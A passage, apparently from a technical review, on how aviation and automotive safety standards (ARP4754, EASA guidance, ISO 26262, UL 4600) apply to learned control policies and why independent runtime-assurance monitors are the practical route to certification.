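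SAE's ARP4754, which sets the general rules for large aircraft, is stricter. It grades development work from A, the most demanding, to E. A function whose failure could be catastrophic normally needs level A. If a catastrophe requires two independent parts to fail, the developer can build one to level A and the other to a lower level, but no lower than C. A monitor built to level A can therefore lower the level required of a learned policy. But even level C software needs written requirements that developers can trace into the design and test, and a learned policy has no such requirements.

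EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks developers for evidence about the training data, the learning process and the explainability of the result. Where this evidence falls short, developers can add protection, such as a monitor that hands over to a conventional backup. EASA's 2024 guidance covers supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning for later, and the first version of ARP6983 is limited to supervised learning. Developers of reinforcement-learning policies therefore have no settled way to get certification credit for careful training, which makes runtime assurance the more practical route.

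Car makers have more freedom. ISO 26262, the general standard for faults in vehicle electronics, lets them divide a safety requirement between independent parts. A checker can be developed to the strictest level, D, while the part it checks needs only ordinary quality management. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on this standard for AI components. UL 4600 requires a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, but does not prescribe a design. A developer who relies on a checker therefore has to show that it detects the relevant dangers and does not fail together with the policy.

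This independence would be hard to demonstrate for several of the machines tested so far. The Sant'Anna rover's side zones were wide enough only if the policy obeyed its own speed limit. Astrobee's policy and ordinary controller shared a position estimate, and that estimate may have been what failed.
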